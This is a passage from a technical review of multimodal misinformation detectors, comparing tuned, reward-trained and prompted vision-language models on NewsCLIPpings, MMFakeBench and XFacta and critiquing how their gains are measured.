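The new results are for PandaGPT, another open model with 7 billion parameters. Without tuning, its accuracy was at chance (49.4%), and web text raised it only to 51.1%. Tuning without web text brought it to 72.7%. Adding unsorted web text then raised accuracy to 79.9%, selection to 82.1%, rewriting to 83.4% and explanations to 84.2%. Each step had also helped Qwen2-VL, but with PandaGPT the unsorted text helped more than selection did.

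Explanations also raised PandaGPT's accuracy on fake pairs from 80.8% to 84.0%, but lowered its accuracy on real pairs from 86.0% to 84.4%. Since only the fake pairs came with explanations, part of the effect may be that the model became more likely to answer no.

### TRUST-VL: training on written chains of checks

E2LVLM and HiEAG give a verdict and then explain it. *TRUST-VL* (Yan, Qi and colleagues, September 2025), by the four researchers who built SNIFFER, instead trains a model to write out a series of checks before ending with "Real" or "Fake". The model also covers false text and manipulated pictures, on the theory that all these tasks share some skills, such as describing a picture and comparing a claim with evidence.

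Its training chains come from GPT-4o, which received an image, a text, the retrieved evidence and a template. For every task, GPT-4o summarized the claims in the text in the first step and described the picture in the second. The next steps depended on the kind of falsehood. For a possible out-of-context image, GPT-4o compared the picture, the caption and the evidence. In the last step, it listed its reasons and gave a verdict.

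When GPT-4o's verdict didn't match the known label, Yan and colleagues added hints based on the label and had it try again. In a separate test without hints, GPT-4o judged 86.5% of the NewsCLIPpings test pairs correctly. If it did about as well on the training pairs, roughly one chain in seven needed hints. The researchers inspected a sample of the chains, approved 98.5% and removed the rest. The final set has 198,253 examples from four datasets, including NewsCLIPpings.

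TRUST-VL builds on LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal model whose language model is a version of Vicuna-13B. Training has three stages:

- The first trains only the connector, on 1.2 million image-text pairs, of which 653,000 come from news. This fits the image vectors to the language model.
- The second trains the connector and the language model on 665,000 synthetic conversations about images, so that the model follows complex instructions better.
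- The third trains the full model on the reasoning chains for three epochs.

The model also has a second path for visual information, similar to SNIFFER's Q-Former. Its 32 learned vectors first take in a question written for the type of falsehood, then collect the matching details from the image. The language model receives these vectors along with the ordinary image vectors. The details collected should therefore differ between a question about altered faces and one about whether the picture fits the caption.

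TRUST-VL uses the caption to search for similar images, but a captioning model converts these images to text before the language model uses them. In the Lahore example, the detector would receive only descriptions of the Twin Towers photographs. If a description said only that a tall building was burning, it would omit the most useful difference. Yan and colleagues list this conversion among their system's limitations.

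TRUST-VL scored 90.35% on NewsCLIPpings, compared with 88.85% for SNIFFER in the same study. A version of TRUST-VL with a 7-billion-parameter language model scored 88.79%, about a point below E2LVLM. The ablation below gives accuracy in percent. The face task comes from DGM4, a dataset of manipulated news images and captions, and the text task comes from Factify2, a set of claims with images and evidence.

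| Version | NewsCLIPpings | Altered faces | Text claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 90.35 | 88.50 | 99.50 |
| No reasoning chains | 85.99 | 80.00 | 87.31 |
| Chains without the two shared steps | 89.00 | 70.90 | 99.20 |
| No question-conditioned module | 87.31 | 72.79 | 89.17 |

The question-conditioned module helps most with faces, where it adds nearly 16 points. Out-of-context pairs gain more from the reasoning chains, which add 4.4 points, or about 317 correct verdicts on the test set.

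### Do the chains teach checking?

A reasoning chain that must end at a known label may not record real checking. On a yes-or-no question, a bad argument will often reach the right answer, and filtering by label will keep it. When GPT-4o gets a hint about the answer, it can choose observations that support that answer. A model trained on such chains might learn to compare a caption with the evidence, or it might predict the verdict from other cues and write an argument in the expected style.

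The 4.4-point gain doesn't settle this, because the version without chains differs from the full model in several ways. It trains on far less text, misses whatever GPT-4o knew about the people and places in the pictures, and gives its verdict immediately. The full model first describes the picture and makes a comparison, which its verdict can draw on.

E2LVLM gives its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation can't affect that verdict. Its 1.4-point gain from explanations must therefore come from changes that training made to the model's parameters. TRUST-VL's reasoning chain comes before its verdict and could affect it directly, though it doesn't necessarily do so.

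Ai and colleagues make a useful distinction here. For a post $x$ with its context, they call a rationale $R$ sufficient if it raises the probability of the verdict $y$ by at least a set amount $\epsilon$:

$$P(y \mid x, R) - P(y \mid x, \varnothing) \ge \epsilon.$$

They call it faithful if the model actually uses $R$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The TRUST-VL ablation tests neither property directly. One direct test would be to edit a chain just before the verdict, for instance by changing the name of the person in the picture to match the caption, and see whether the verdict changes.

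Some results suggest that the content of the reasoning matters as well as its form. TRUST-VL did worse on faces when trained on structured arguments without the two shared steps than when trained with no reasoning chains. The quality of the model that wrote the explanations mattered too. When the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B prepared E2LVLM's training data, a 7-billion-parameter detector scored 87.6%, slightly below the 88.5% of the version trained without explanations. The smaller model may also have handled the evidence less well, which could explain part of the drop, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that any explanation in the right format is enough.

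It is less clear whether TRUST-VL learned to check the evidence. When Yan and colleagues replaced all of the evidence with randomly chosen irrelevant items, the model still judged 81.96% of the NewsCLIPpings pairs correctly. Most verdicts therefore didn't depend on relevant evidence. The model may have rightly ignored the irrelevant items and gone back to the picture, as a careful human checker would. The result could equally mean that the model decides mainly from the pair, and that its written comparison with the evidence has little effect on the verdict. The reasoning chains seem to teach the model to write useful descriptions, but these experiments don't show that it reaches its verdicts through the checks it writes down.

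### Rewarding results instead of imitating arguments

*Cultivating Forensic Reasoning for Generalizable Multimodal Manipulation Detection* (2026) makes a similar criticism of supervised tuning, which it describes as mimicking outputs without building robust reasoning. Several detectors from 2026 add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a formula scores them. The usual method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each example the model produces a group of $G$ answers with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and each answer gets the score

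$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. This method doesn't need handwritten example arguments, but researchers must decide what to reward.

Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MM-VeriAgent*, applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their model can call up to three tools per post, from a set of nine that includes web search, forgery detectors and a captioning model. They used MMFakeBench, a dataset with truthful posts and three kinds of false ones: false text, fake pictures, and mismatched pairs. The reward for one attempt is

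$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{verdict}} + 2\,R_{\text{type}} + 2\,R_{\text{type}} R_{\text{evidence}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{format}}.$$

$R_{\text{verdict}}$, $R_{\text{type}}$ and $R_{\text{format}}$ are each 1 or 0. $R_{\text{evidence}}$ measures the overlap between the tool results the model cites and a reference list, and it counts only if the model has named the right type. A correct "fake" verdict with the wrong type can earn at most 0.6 out of 4.6 points, so lucky verdicts add little to the reward.

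The main experiment compares training by imitation with training by rewards on the same examples. After learning to imitate GPT-5-mini's tool use on 8,000 posts, the model chose the correct one of the four classes 59.6% of the time. Imitation training on another 2,000 posts raised its accuracy to 59.8%, while reward training with GRPO on those same 2,000 posts raised it to 70.4%. Without the evidence reward, GRPO training raised accuracy to 66.1%.

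This is better evidence than an ordinary ablation because the extra posts are the same in both cases. But part of the 10.6-point difference could come from the two methods' different training signals. GPT-5-mini scored only 57.1% with these tools, so training the model to imitate it may have passed on its mistakes, while GRPO scored every attempt against the true label. Li and colleagues tested the model only on MMFakeBench, which was also the source of its training examples.

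The tool tests also bear on TRUST-VL's use of captions. On a balanced set of truthful and mismatched pairs, GPT-5-mini was right 53% of the time on its own and 92% of the time with a written description of the image. Turning images into text can therefore help a model, even if the text leaves out detail.

*ThinkDeception* (2026), a paper on the neighboring task of deception detection, warns that rewarding only the final answer can produce fluent reasoning with no connection to what the model perceives. In *MIC*, Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues (2026) therefore rewarded the explanation too. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on news captions, each paired with the original photograph and with an AI-edited copy in which one detail, such as a flag, contradicts the caption. The edited copies are not out-of-context images, but the task also requires comparing a picture with a claim.

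Their results are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores of the two classes. The F1 score for a class combines the share of items given that label that belong to the class with the share of the class that the detector finds. GRPO raised macro-F1 by 4.67 points over imitation alone, to 94.88%. When the edits introduced objects that were absent from training, it raised the score by 4.11 points, to 90.26%.

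However, training rewarded explanations for their vector similarity to a reference text, which GPT-5.5 had drafted and people had checked. An explanation can closely resemble the reference and still name the wrong country. Of the 30 model failures that Zeng and colleagues examined, nine involved a wrong country or brand, and in five the model described something that was not in the image.

Ni (2026), in *SAFE-MR*, took a more direct approach to the link between evidence and verdict. The system gives two outputs, a verdict and an estimate $s$ of whether the evidence is sufficient to justify one. If $s$ is too low or the verdict too uncertain, the system abstains. During training, Ni removed the decisive items from a set of evidence $E$ to leave a weaker set $E^-$, and penalized the model by

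$$\max\big(0,\; 0.2 - s(E) + s(E^-)\big).$$

The penalty disappears only when the estimate with the full evidence is at least 0.2 higher than the estimate without the key evidence. This trains the model to be less willing to decide when the key evidence is missing, which it does not learn directly from any written reasoning chain.

To test this, Ni used 600 posts, each with nine versions of the evidence, including deletions and misleading additions. When the system answered only the 80% of cases it rated safest, it was wrong on 8.5% of them, compared with 13.8% when cases were selected by the probability of the verdict alone. The test used the same kinds of changes as the training, which favors the method. Sufficiency is also partly a matter of judgment, since two annotators agreed on only 82% of the examples they both labeled. SAFE-MR's macro-F1 of 91.2% on NewsCLIPpings comes from Ni's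 own split, so it can't be ranked against E2LVLM's 89.9% and TRUST-VL's 90.35%.

### MiD-VLM: a high score on familiar data

*MiD-VLM* (Prasad and Chakravarthi, 2026) reports an even higher figure without web search or reasoning chains, an F1 score of 0.968 for false pairs on the validation split. It uses DGM4+, an extension of DGM4 with about 5,000 image-caption pairs. Some of the false captions describe a quite different story from the one in the photograph, and others change only a descriptive detail. The detector passes features from two frozen image models, SigLIP and DINOv2, to Qwen2-VL-7B. SigLIP also encodes the caption. LoRA adapts about 0.12% of Qwen2-VL's parameters, and training on 3,500 pairs took about six minutes.

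That score needs a baseline. The published accuracy of 96.13% corresponds to 721 correct answers out of 750, and 446 of the pairs are false. A detector that called every pair false would have an F1 of

$$\frac{2 \times 446}{2 \times 446 + 304} \approx 0.75.$$

MiD-VLM is well above this, with 29 errors. But Prasad and Chakravarthi also used the validation split to choose the best of five training epochs, and the labels of the separate test split are not public. Choosing the epoch this way probably had little effect, since the last three epochs all scored between 0.965 and 0.968.

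It is even less clear what the model learned, because the training and validation pairs come from the same collection. Any habit in how its makers wrote the false captions would help the model on both. The model reached 93.2% accuracy after seeing each training pair once. Prasad and Chakravarthi take this fast learning as a sign that the pretrained features need little adaptation, but the model would learn just as fast from an easy surface pattern. Training a version on captions alone would help to distinguish these explanations, but they report no such test. The version that used SigLIP's features but not DINOv2's did slightly better on the true-or-false question, with an F1 of 0.977.

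MiD-VLM must also mark the misleading words in a caption, but it marked none in 207 of the 446 false pairs. It can evidently label a caption false without locating the error.

A detector that is accurate on familiar data may do poorly on a new dataset. Yan and colleagues report that HAMMER, an earlier detector for the original DGM4, had an accuracy of 86.39% on that dataset. Prasad and Chakravarthi report that its accuracy fell to 19.10% on DGM4+, far below what guessing would achieve.

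## Prompting general models without training them

Prompting a general model requires no training pairs. By 2025, general models had become good enough that prompting them could rival SNIFFER, which reached 88.4% on NewsCLIPpings after training.

In *CMIE*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) first tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4V, on the full NewsCLIPpings test set, using a plain prompt that supplied the image and caption and asked whether there was misinformation between them. GPT-4o judged 83% of the pairs correctly, accepting 89% of the truthful ones and rejecting 76% of the false ones. Untuned InstructBLIP had rejected fewer than 5% of the false pairs.

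A second prompt added the titles of web pages on which the image had appeared. Accuracy rose only to 85%, with GPT-4o rejecting 86% of the false pairs and accepting 83% of the truthful ones. Compared with the first prompt, it caught about 360 more false pairs but wrongly rejected about 220 more truthful ones, out of 3,632 of each kind. Web text had also made SNIFFER reject more pairs of both kinds.

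Li and colleagues trace the new errors to two causes. Some titles had little to do with the caption's subject, and GPT-4o, when given titles, tended to check whether the caption agreed with them instead of whether it was connected to the picture. A truthful caption can easily fail that check, since the same photograph may illustrate several stories.

### CMIE: a reason first, then the evidence

CMIE, the method that Li and colleagues built in response, makes GPT-4o look for that connection before it considers the evidence. The evidence consists of page titles from an image search and visual entities, which Li and colleagues collected in the same way as Abdelnabi and colleagues. GPT-4o then works through three prompts. If $I$ is the image, $T$ the caption, $E_i$ a page title and $V$ the list of visual entities, the steps are

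$$(R, c) = M_1(I, T),$$
$$(s_i, x_i) = M_2(I, T, R, E_i),$$
$$y = M_3\big(I, T, R, c, \{E_i, s_i, x_i\}, V\big).$$

$M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ are the same frozen model, GPT-4o, with different prompts. $M_1$ gives a reason $R$ why the image and caption might appear together, and a score $c$ from 0 to 10 for how well they fit. $M_2$ breaks that reason into topics and gives each title a relevance score $s_i$, also from 0 to 10, with an explanation $x_i$. $M_3$ receives all of this and gives the verdict $y$ and an explanation. No formula combines the scores, and the prompts don't define what a 6 or an 8 means, so how much each score counts is left to GPT-4o. If the search finds nothing, the system judges the image and caption alone.

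One published example has a caption about schools, such as Cleve House in Bristol, that consider it important to keep playground games alive. The photograph shows children with flags and a baton. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o found no conflict and accepted the pair.

In CMIE's first step, GPT-4o scored the pair 8, presumably because schoolchildren fit a caption about school games. The image search had returned titles about the 2014 Commonwealth Games in Glasgow, including one about the Queen's Baton Relay, the procession that precedes the Games. In the second step, GPT-4o's scores and explanations linked the picture more closely to the Games than to playgrounds. In the third step, GPT-4o rejected the pair because the children were taking part in a Commonwealth Games event.

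The example shows how the second step can correct the first. It doesn't show an advantage over simply adding the titles to the prompt, because GPT-4o rejected this pair with that method too.

### What each step contributed

The full method reached 91%. Li and colleagues also report figures for each class under the heading of accuracy, but the first two rows match the precision figures elsewhere in their study. Precision is the share of pairs given a label that belong to that class. It is easy to confuse with real and fake accuracy, which are the shares of all real or all fake pairs that were labelled correctly.

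On a balanced test set, one can be worked out from the other. If $r$ is real accuracy and $f$ is fake accuracy, then

$$P_{\text{real}} = \frac{r}{r + (1-f)}, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = \frac{f}{f + (1-r)}.$$

Solving these two equations gives the last two columns of the bottom three rows below, to within about a point. Li and colleagues report the top two rows directly, and the equations reproduce them. All figures are percentages.

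| Version | Accuracy | Precision, real | Precision, fake | Real accuracy | Fake accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 83 | 79 | 87 | 89 | 76 |
| With page titles | 85 | 86 | 83 | 83 | 86 |
| And a reason for the pairing | 87 | 83 | 91 | 92 | 81 |
| And scores for the titles | 90 | 87 | 94 | 95 | 86 |
| And visual entities | 91 | 88 | 93 | 93 | 87 |

GPT-4o accepted more pairs when prompted for a reason. Its accuracy rose by about nine points on truthful pairs and fell by about five on false ones. Li and colleagues interpret the same row of results as a gain on false pairs because they treat precision as accuracy. The calculated figures make more sense given the prompt, since having to explain why the picture and caption belong together encourages the model to find a link. Scoring the titles then brought accuracy on false pairs back to 86% and kept the gain on truthful pairs.

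The first step's errors fit this account. GPT-4o found a strong connection in 1,278 false pairs, about 35% of all false pairs, but a weak one in only 36 truthful pairs. The later steps corrected 70% of the mistakes on false pairs, leaving about 380. The full method missed roughly 460 false pairs, so about four in five of its misses began with a convincing but wrong reason in the first step.

The method is also somewhat sensitive to wording. Accuracy was 88% when Li and colleagues rephrased the task in the final prompt, and 89% when they swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". They describe this as largely stable, which is fair for a working system, but a drop of two or three points is as large as any single gain in the table and would erase most or all of CMIE's lead over SNIFFER. A ranking of prompting methods that differ by two points is therefore unreliable unless each has been tested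 with several wordings. CMIE also improved on the plain use of titles with Google's Gemini-pro, though that model did worse than GPT-4o overall.

### Earlier ways to combine prompts with search

In 2024, two groups tried other ways to divide the work between a general model and a search engine. *LEMMA* (Xuan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) has GPT-4V write its own search queries. GPT-4V first judges the post and decides whether it needs outside information. If it does, it writes a short title for the post and several questions about the doubtful points, and the system searches the web with them. A separate image search collects the titles of pages that contain the picture. GPT-4V then filters the results, extracts passages that support or contradict the post, and judges again. If it still can't verify the post, the system keeps its first verdict.

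LEMMA raised GPT-4V's accuracy from 75.7% to 82.4% on 769 Twitter posts and from 73.4% to 82.8% on 806 Reddit posts. Without the image search, LEMMA scored 78.1% on Twitter and 79.2% on Reddit, so the search helped on both sets. Telling GPT-4V to think step by step, with no search, raised its accuracy by two points on Reddit but lowered it by almost eight on Twitter. The longer reasoning made it less likely to call a Twitter post false.

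These gains may come partly from leaked evidence. To find pages that refute the claim, LEMMA puts the words "fake news" before the title it searches for. For an old rumor, such a page could well be a fact-check of the same post. Finding it helps someone who wants to know whether a rumor has already been debunked, but it is little evidence of how the system would handle a new one.

LEMMA also did less well on NewsCLIPpings. Li and colleagues measured its accuracy there at 81%, two points below GPT-4o with the plain prompt. Its precision figures imply that it accepted about 94% of truthful pairs and rejected only about 67% of false ones. The Cleve House pair suggests that LEMMA accepts some false pairs because its search finds nothing to contradict the caption. In that case, the search confirmed that the school exists and offers gardening, netball and chess, and LEMMA accepted the pair even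 though nothing in those pages connected the caption to the picture.

Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2024), in *Multimodal Misinformation Detection using Large Vision-Language Models*, concentrated on choosing the evidence. Their retrieval component, LVLM4EV, starts with the 100 texts or images that a conventional search ranks highest for a claim. It asks a model whether each one is relevant and ranks them by the probability of the answer:

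$$p_j = \begin{cases} p_j(\text{Yes}) & \text{if the model answers yes} \\ \lambda\,(1 - p_j(\text{No})) & \text{if it answers no,} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is small enough to put every rejected item below every accepted one. The second component, LVLM4FV, checks the claim separately against each of the top items and takes a majority vote.

Voting gives every item the same weight, so four pages that merely discuss the same topic can outvote the one page that identifies the photograph. CMIE's final prompt at least lets the model base its verdict on a single decisive title.

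The two components used open models with about 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the system was tested on text claims from fact-checking sites, not out-of-context pairs. With the text and images it retrieved itself, the system had an F1 score of 45.1% over three classes (supported, refuted and not enough information). With the evidence that the fact-checkers had used, the score rose to 53.4%, but the small models still misjudged many claims. The wording of the prompt also affected how well text evidence was ranked. Asking whether a passage was related to the claim put a relevant item first 26% of the time, compared with 20% when the question was whether both mentioned the same person or topic.

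### MMFakeBench and its three-step agent

NewsCLIPpings contains only one kind of falsehood, so a detector can be told in advance what to look for. *MMFakeBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) mixes several kinds. Of its 11,000 image-text pairs, 30% are truthful, 30% have false text, 10% have a manipulated or AI-generated image, and 30% have an image and text that don't match. A detector must assign each pair to one of these four classes. Some of the mismatched pairs come from NewsCLIPpings, but others were made by editing a word in the caption or an object in the picture, so the mismatch score only partly measures how well a detector identifies out-of-context images.

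Liu and colleagues tested 15 general models with a standard prompt and no tuning. On the 10,000 test pairs, the models with about 7 billion parameters had macro-F1 scores between 4.9% and 19.0%, LLaVA-1.6 with 34 billion parameters scored 25.4%, and GPT-4V scored 48.8%. Of the 7-billion-parameter models, VILA and PandaGPT were right on exactly 30.0% of the pairs, the same accuracy as always answering with one of the three larger classes.

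MMD-Agent splits the question into three checks. The model first examines the text with help from Wikipedia, then looks for signs of manipulation in the image, and finally compares the two. This raised GPT-4V's macro-F1 to 61.5% and LLaVA's to 47.7%. Mismatches between image and text were still GPT-4V's weakest class on the 1,000 validation pairs, with an F1 of 56.5%, compared with 67.2% for false text.

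In an ablation with LLaVA on the validation pairs, nearly all the improvement on mismatches came from asking about them as a separate question. Splitting the task into three questions raised the F1 for this class from 38.6% to 49.0%. When Liu and colleagues added written reasoning to all three checks, it rose only to 49.2%, though the reasoning did help with false text and manipulated images.

People also found the benchmark hard. Eighty participants classified 50 posts each and chose the right class 37.9% of the time. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that their data is realistic and difficult. It could equally mean that the boundaries between the classes are hard to guess, since a person may see that a post is false and still put it in the wrong class.

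MMD-Agent runs the same checks on every post. Later agents such as DEFAME and T²Agent choose each next step based on the post. Li and colleagues note in their MM-VeriAgent paper that this adapts better to each case but takes more computation.

### One good prompt against the agent

*Verification-Notebook Learning for Source-Aware Multimodal Misinformation Detection* (Tan, July 2026) compared MMD-Agent with much simpler prompting. All the main comparisons used GPT-4o and 2,000 MMFakeBench test posts. A minimal prompt, which gave little more than the names of the four classes, reached a macro-F1 of 45.2%, and MMD-Agent reached 57.3%. But a single call with a fuller prompt, which defined each class and told GPT-4o to check the text, the image and their consistency separately, reached 63.4%.

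The better prompt added 18.2 points without any search or extra calls. This gain makes the earlier evidence for MMD-Agent look weaker, because much of the agent's advantage over a standard prompt may have come from explaining the task more clearly. Working in several steps may still help, since Tan didn't give MMD-Agent the improved definitions, and an agent that had them might also have scored higher. Adding a general instruction to reason step by step lowered the single call's score slightly, to 62.1%.

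Tan then tried to improve the prompt automatically with Verification-Notebook Learning, which uses GPT-4o in two roles. As the verifier, GPT-4o classifies labeled posts using a notebook of short rules. As the editor, it reads the verifier's reasoning alongside the correct labels and adds general lessons to the notebook. The system develops several versions of the notebook in parallel, tests them on 300 other labeled posts and keeps the best. GPT-4o's parameters never change, and the finished notebook stays fixed during testing. In one run, the system produced the best version after 160 posts, with 22 notes totaling 547 tokens.

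One lesson came from a post captioned "Black Canary is real". The verifier had called it a mismatch because the picture didn't fit the caption, but the correct class was false text because Black Canary is a fictional character. The resulting rule was to check whether the caption itself is false before considering a mismatch. The notebook also made GPT-4o more likely to accept illustrative pictures, such as a photograph of a Wall Street sign beside a caption about an investment company. GPT-4o had rejected that pair as a mismatch when given similar labeled posts and Wikipedia text instead of the notebook.

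With the notebook and Wikipedia text, GPT-4o reached a macro-F1 of 73.2%, 15.9 points above MMD-Agent. The other scores divide this lead into parts:

- the better prompt accounts for 6.1 points;
- adding Wikipedia text to that prompt accounts for another 1.8, which brings the score to 65.2%;
- adding the notebook accounts for the remaining 8.0.

Removing the Wikipedia text from the full system lowered its score by 3.0 points to 70.2%, still higher than any version without a notebook. Encyclopedia articles are mainly useful for checking facts in the text. They rarely show where a particular news photograph came from, so this small drop doesn't show how much an image search would help.

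Tan trained no parameters, but the notebook's rules came from labeled MMFakeBench posts and were tested on posts from the same benchmark. Some of the rules may be useful on any dataset. Others, like the one from the Black Canary post, mostly match this benchmark's convention for labeling posts that are false in more than one way. They improve the four-way score without necessarily helping the model detect more false posts. The advantage over tuning is that a person can read all 22 notes and look for such rules.

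### Which general models have faced the task

Published studies that prompt general models on NewsCLIPpings appear to have tested none newer than GPT-4o, from 2024. The table gives accuracy in percent for models without task training. The rows come from different studies, which used different prompts.

| Model | Image and caption only | With web text |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 47.4 | 84.5 |
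| PandaGPT | 49.4 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.1 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4V (400 pairs) | 75.5 | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 85 |

The SNIFFER study's figure of 84.5% for InstructBLIP is doubtful and may cover an easier set of pairs. If that figure is excluded, the choice of model has mattered far more than any prompting method. GPT-4o with a plain prompt and no search beat Qwen2-VL-7B with web text by six points.

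Recent studies have mostly not tested newer general models on NewsCLIPpings without training them. Ni used GPT-5.6-Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, to draft labels for whether evidence was sufficient, but compared SAFE-MR only with trained detectors. Xiao and colleagues compared retrieval and prompting strategies, but on real posts rather than NewsCLIPpings. Newer models don't always perform better. In the MM-VeriAgent tests, GPT-5-mini did little better than chance on mismatches when it had no written description of the image.

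The best available hint comes from a broader benchmark, *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026), which tested leading models on claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. All the claims date from the first quarter of 2026, after the models' training data ends. Each claim has an integrity score between −1 (false or misleading) and +1 (acceptable as presented), and the error is the squared difference between this score and the model's estimate. A complete reversal gives an error of 4, and always answering 0 gives an error of at most 1. These are the average errors on claims with images, where lower is better.

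| Model | No search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.050 | 1.141 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.644 | 0.271 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.508 | 0.335 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.451 | 0.134 |

GPT-4o did worse than a system that always says it is unsure, and web search made its results slightly worse. The three newer models did much better, and search cut Claude Opus 4.6's error by about 70%. Rothermel and colleagues excluded pages published after the claim, to avoid leaked evidence.

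They also ran Claude Opus 4.6 inside DEFAME, the fact-checking agent. The model's error was higher in DEFAME than with a plain search tool, at 0.157 against 0.134 on image claims and 0.282 against 0.183 across all claims. This agrees with Tan's finding that a more elaborate procedure doesn't always improve on a capable model with clear instructions.

VeriTaS doesn't provide the missing score for out-of-context images, because its image claims also include false text and AI-generated pictures, and the published error figures don't separate them. Language models produced most of the acceptable claims by rewriting false ones, and four models scored the claims using fact-checkers' articles. The labels seem sound, since people who checked 204 of the results agreed with the broad verdict 97.5% of the time. But GPT-5.2 was used for both the rewriting and the scoring, and it was also one of the models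 tested.

It is therefore unknown whether CMIE's extra steps would still add eight points to a model from 2026. A model that is already good at judging which search results matter might gain little from scoring them one by one. It might also exceed 91% with a plain prompt, which would considerably change the comparison between prompting and training.

A high score on NewsCLIPpings would be hard to interpret, though, because its news stories date from 2021 or earlier and a new model may have been trained on many of them. Rothermel and colleagues found that, without search, the average error rose from about 0.6 on claims from before a model's knowledge cutoff to more than 0.8 on later ones. GPT-4o's 83% could partly reflect the same advantage, since recognizing a photograph from its original article would let the model detect a swap without comparing the picture and caption.

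## Experiments that change what evidence the model sees

Comparing two detectors rarely shows how much their evidence helps, because the model, training and prompt usually differ too. A cleaner experiment keeps the model and posts the same and changes only the evidence supplied by the search. In August 2025, Xiao and colleagues published a detailed experiment of this kind, using a dataset they had built for it.

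### XFacta: recent posts from X

XFacta contains 2,400 posts from X, half real and half false, dated January 2024 to April 2025. All were posted after October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ends. The false posts come from content that BBC journalists or X's Community Notes (corrections written by users) had flagged. The real ones come from CNN, Fox News, The Guardian and the BBC.

The researchers collected the false posts first and then about five times as many real ones. From the real posts, they chose enough to match the number of false ones on each topic, such as politics or sports. To match the images as well, they used SigLIP to turn each one into a vector, and an algorithm picked the real posts whose images, as a group, most resembled those of the false posts.

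This makes it harder to guess the label from the subject or the look of the picture, but it doesn't remove differences in writing style. Every real post also comes from a large newsroom. Other outlets usually cover the same events, so a web search would confirm these posts much more easily than a truthful post by a bystander at a minor accident.

Each false post has one or more labels for what is wrong with it: a manipulated or generated image, an authentic image from another event, or a false claim in the text. Xiao and colleagues randomly chose 120 real and 120 false posts as a development set for comparing search methods, and kept the other 2,160 for testing.

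### Eight ways to search

Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the 240 development posts without evidence and then with the results of one search at a time. The model reasoned step by step and gave a verdict with a confidence score from 0 to 100. Five of the eight searches used Google. Three of these were the basic kinds of retrieval, and the other two looked for text or images using questions that a language model wrote about doubtful details. The remaining three searches used DuckDuckGo to find text, images or news.

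The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy in percent with the Google searches. The last two columns cover only the false posts with an out-of-context image.

| Evidence | All | Real | False | Out of context | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 50.8 | 90.8 | 93.8 | 77.0 |
| Text-to-text | 87.1 | 97.5 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 84.0 |
| Text-to-image | 81.7 | 75.8 | 87.5 | 85.4 | 81.0 |
| Image-to-text | 77.9 | 70.0 | 85.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |
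| Model-written queries, text | 77.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 60.4 | 88.7 |
| Model-written queries, images | 69.2 | 51.7 | 86.7 | 79.2 | 82.9 |

Text-to-text retrieval gave the highest overall accuracy, but all of the gain came from GPT-4o accepting 56 more real posts. It also missed 17 more false ones. Every search, including the three that used DuckDuckGo, lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on false posts.

For many uses, it would be worth missing more false posts to raise fewer false alarms. Without evidence, GPT-4o called 168 posts false and was right about 109 of them, or 65%. With text-to-text evidence, it called only 95 posts false and was right about 92, or 97%. At the same error rates, a platform where 100 posts in 10,000 were false would have about 250 false alarms instead of nearly 4,900, but would catch 77 false posts instead of 91. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because the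 real posts tested here came from large newsrooms.

GPT-4o did slightly worse with the images from model-written queries than with no evidence, which contradicts Xiao and colleagues' statement that all types of evidence improve accuracy. DuckDuckGo's text and image searches helped less than Google's, but its news search reached 84.2% accuracy and was more even across the two classes, with 80.0% on real posts and 88.3% on false ones.

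### Proof of the event is not proof of the picture

Xiao and colleagues attribute the false posts that GPT-4o no longer caught when given evidence to the limit of text-to-text retrieval seen in the Lahore example. Such retrieval can confirm that the event in a caption happened, but not that the photograph shows it. In several of their examples, GPT-4o correctly doubted the post without evidence, then changed its verdict when the retrieved text confirmed the event.

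The out-of-context column fits this explanation, but the subset is small. The percentages correspond to 48 posts, of which GPT-4o got 45 right without evidence and 37 right with text-to-text evidence. If the evidence changed only eight verdicts, all from right to wrong, chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. If it made 11 right verdicts wrong and corrected three wrong ones, the figure would be about 6%. Xiao and colleagues don't report how many verdicts changed in each direction.

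Part of the drop is also less serious than it looks. Without evidence, GPT-4o called about half of the real posts false, so it probably got some of the out-of-context posts right only because it tended to answer "false". Evidence that weakens this tendency will also remove some correct verdicts that had no good basis.

The result for model-written queries is harder to dismiss. With the text these queries found, GPT-4o judged 29 of the 48 posts correctly, down from 45 without evidence, while its average confidence rose from 77 to almost 89. Most of the queries paraphrased the caption. Those that asked about a specific detail sometimes picked the wrong one, and the answers then made the post seem true when it was false for another reason.

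This also weakens the case that Xiao and colleagues make for image-to-text retrieval. They call it the best search across types of misinformation, partly because GPT-4o's confidence was high with it. But GPT-4o's confidence was even higher with the evidence that led to the most errors. On out-of-context images, GPT-4o classified one fewer post correctly with image-to-text retrieval than with text-to-image retrieval. Image-to-text retrieval did better on manipulated or generated images, where GPT-4o detected all 29, compared with 26 without evidence. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, it also raised accuracy on false posts overall from 65.0% to 74.1%, the largest gain of any search.

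### Removing one search at a time

Adding one search to a model with no other retrieved evidence measures how much that search helps on its own, while removing one from a system that has several measures what the others can't replace. *DEFAME* (2024) runs the second kind of test on its fact-checking agent, which uses GPT-4o to choose among web search, image search, reverse image search and a tool that estimates the country where a picture was taken. The searches exclude major fact-checking sites and, when the claim's date is known, return only pages published before that date.

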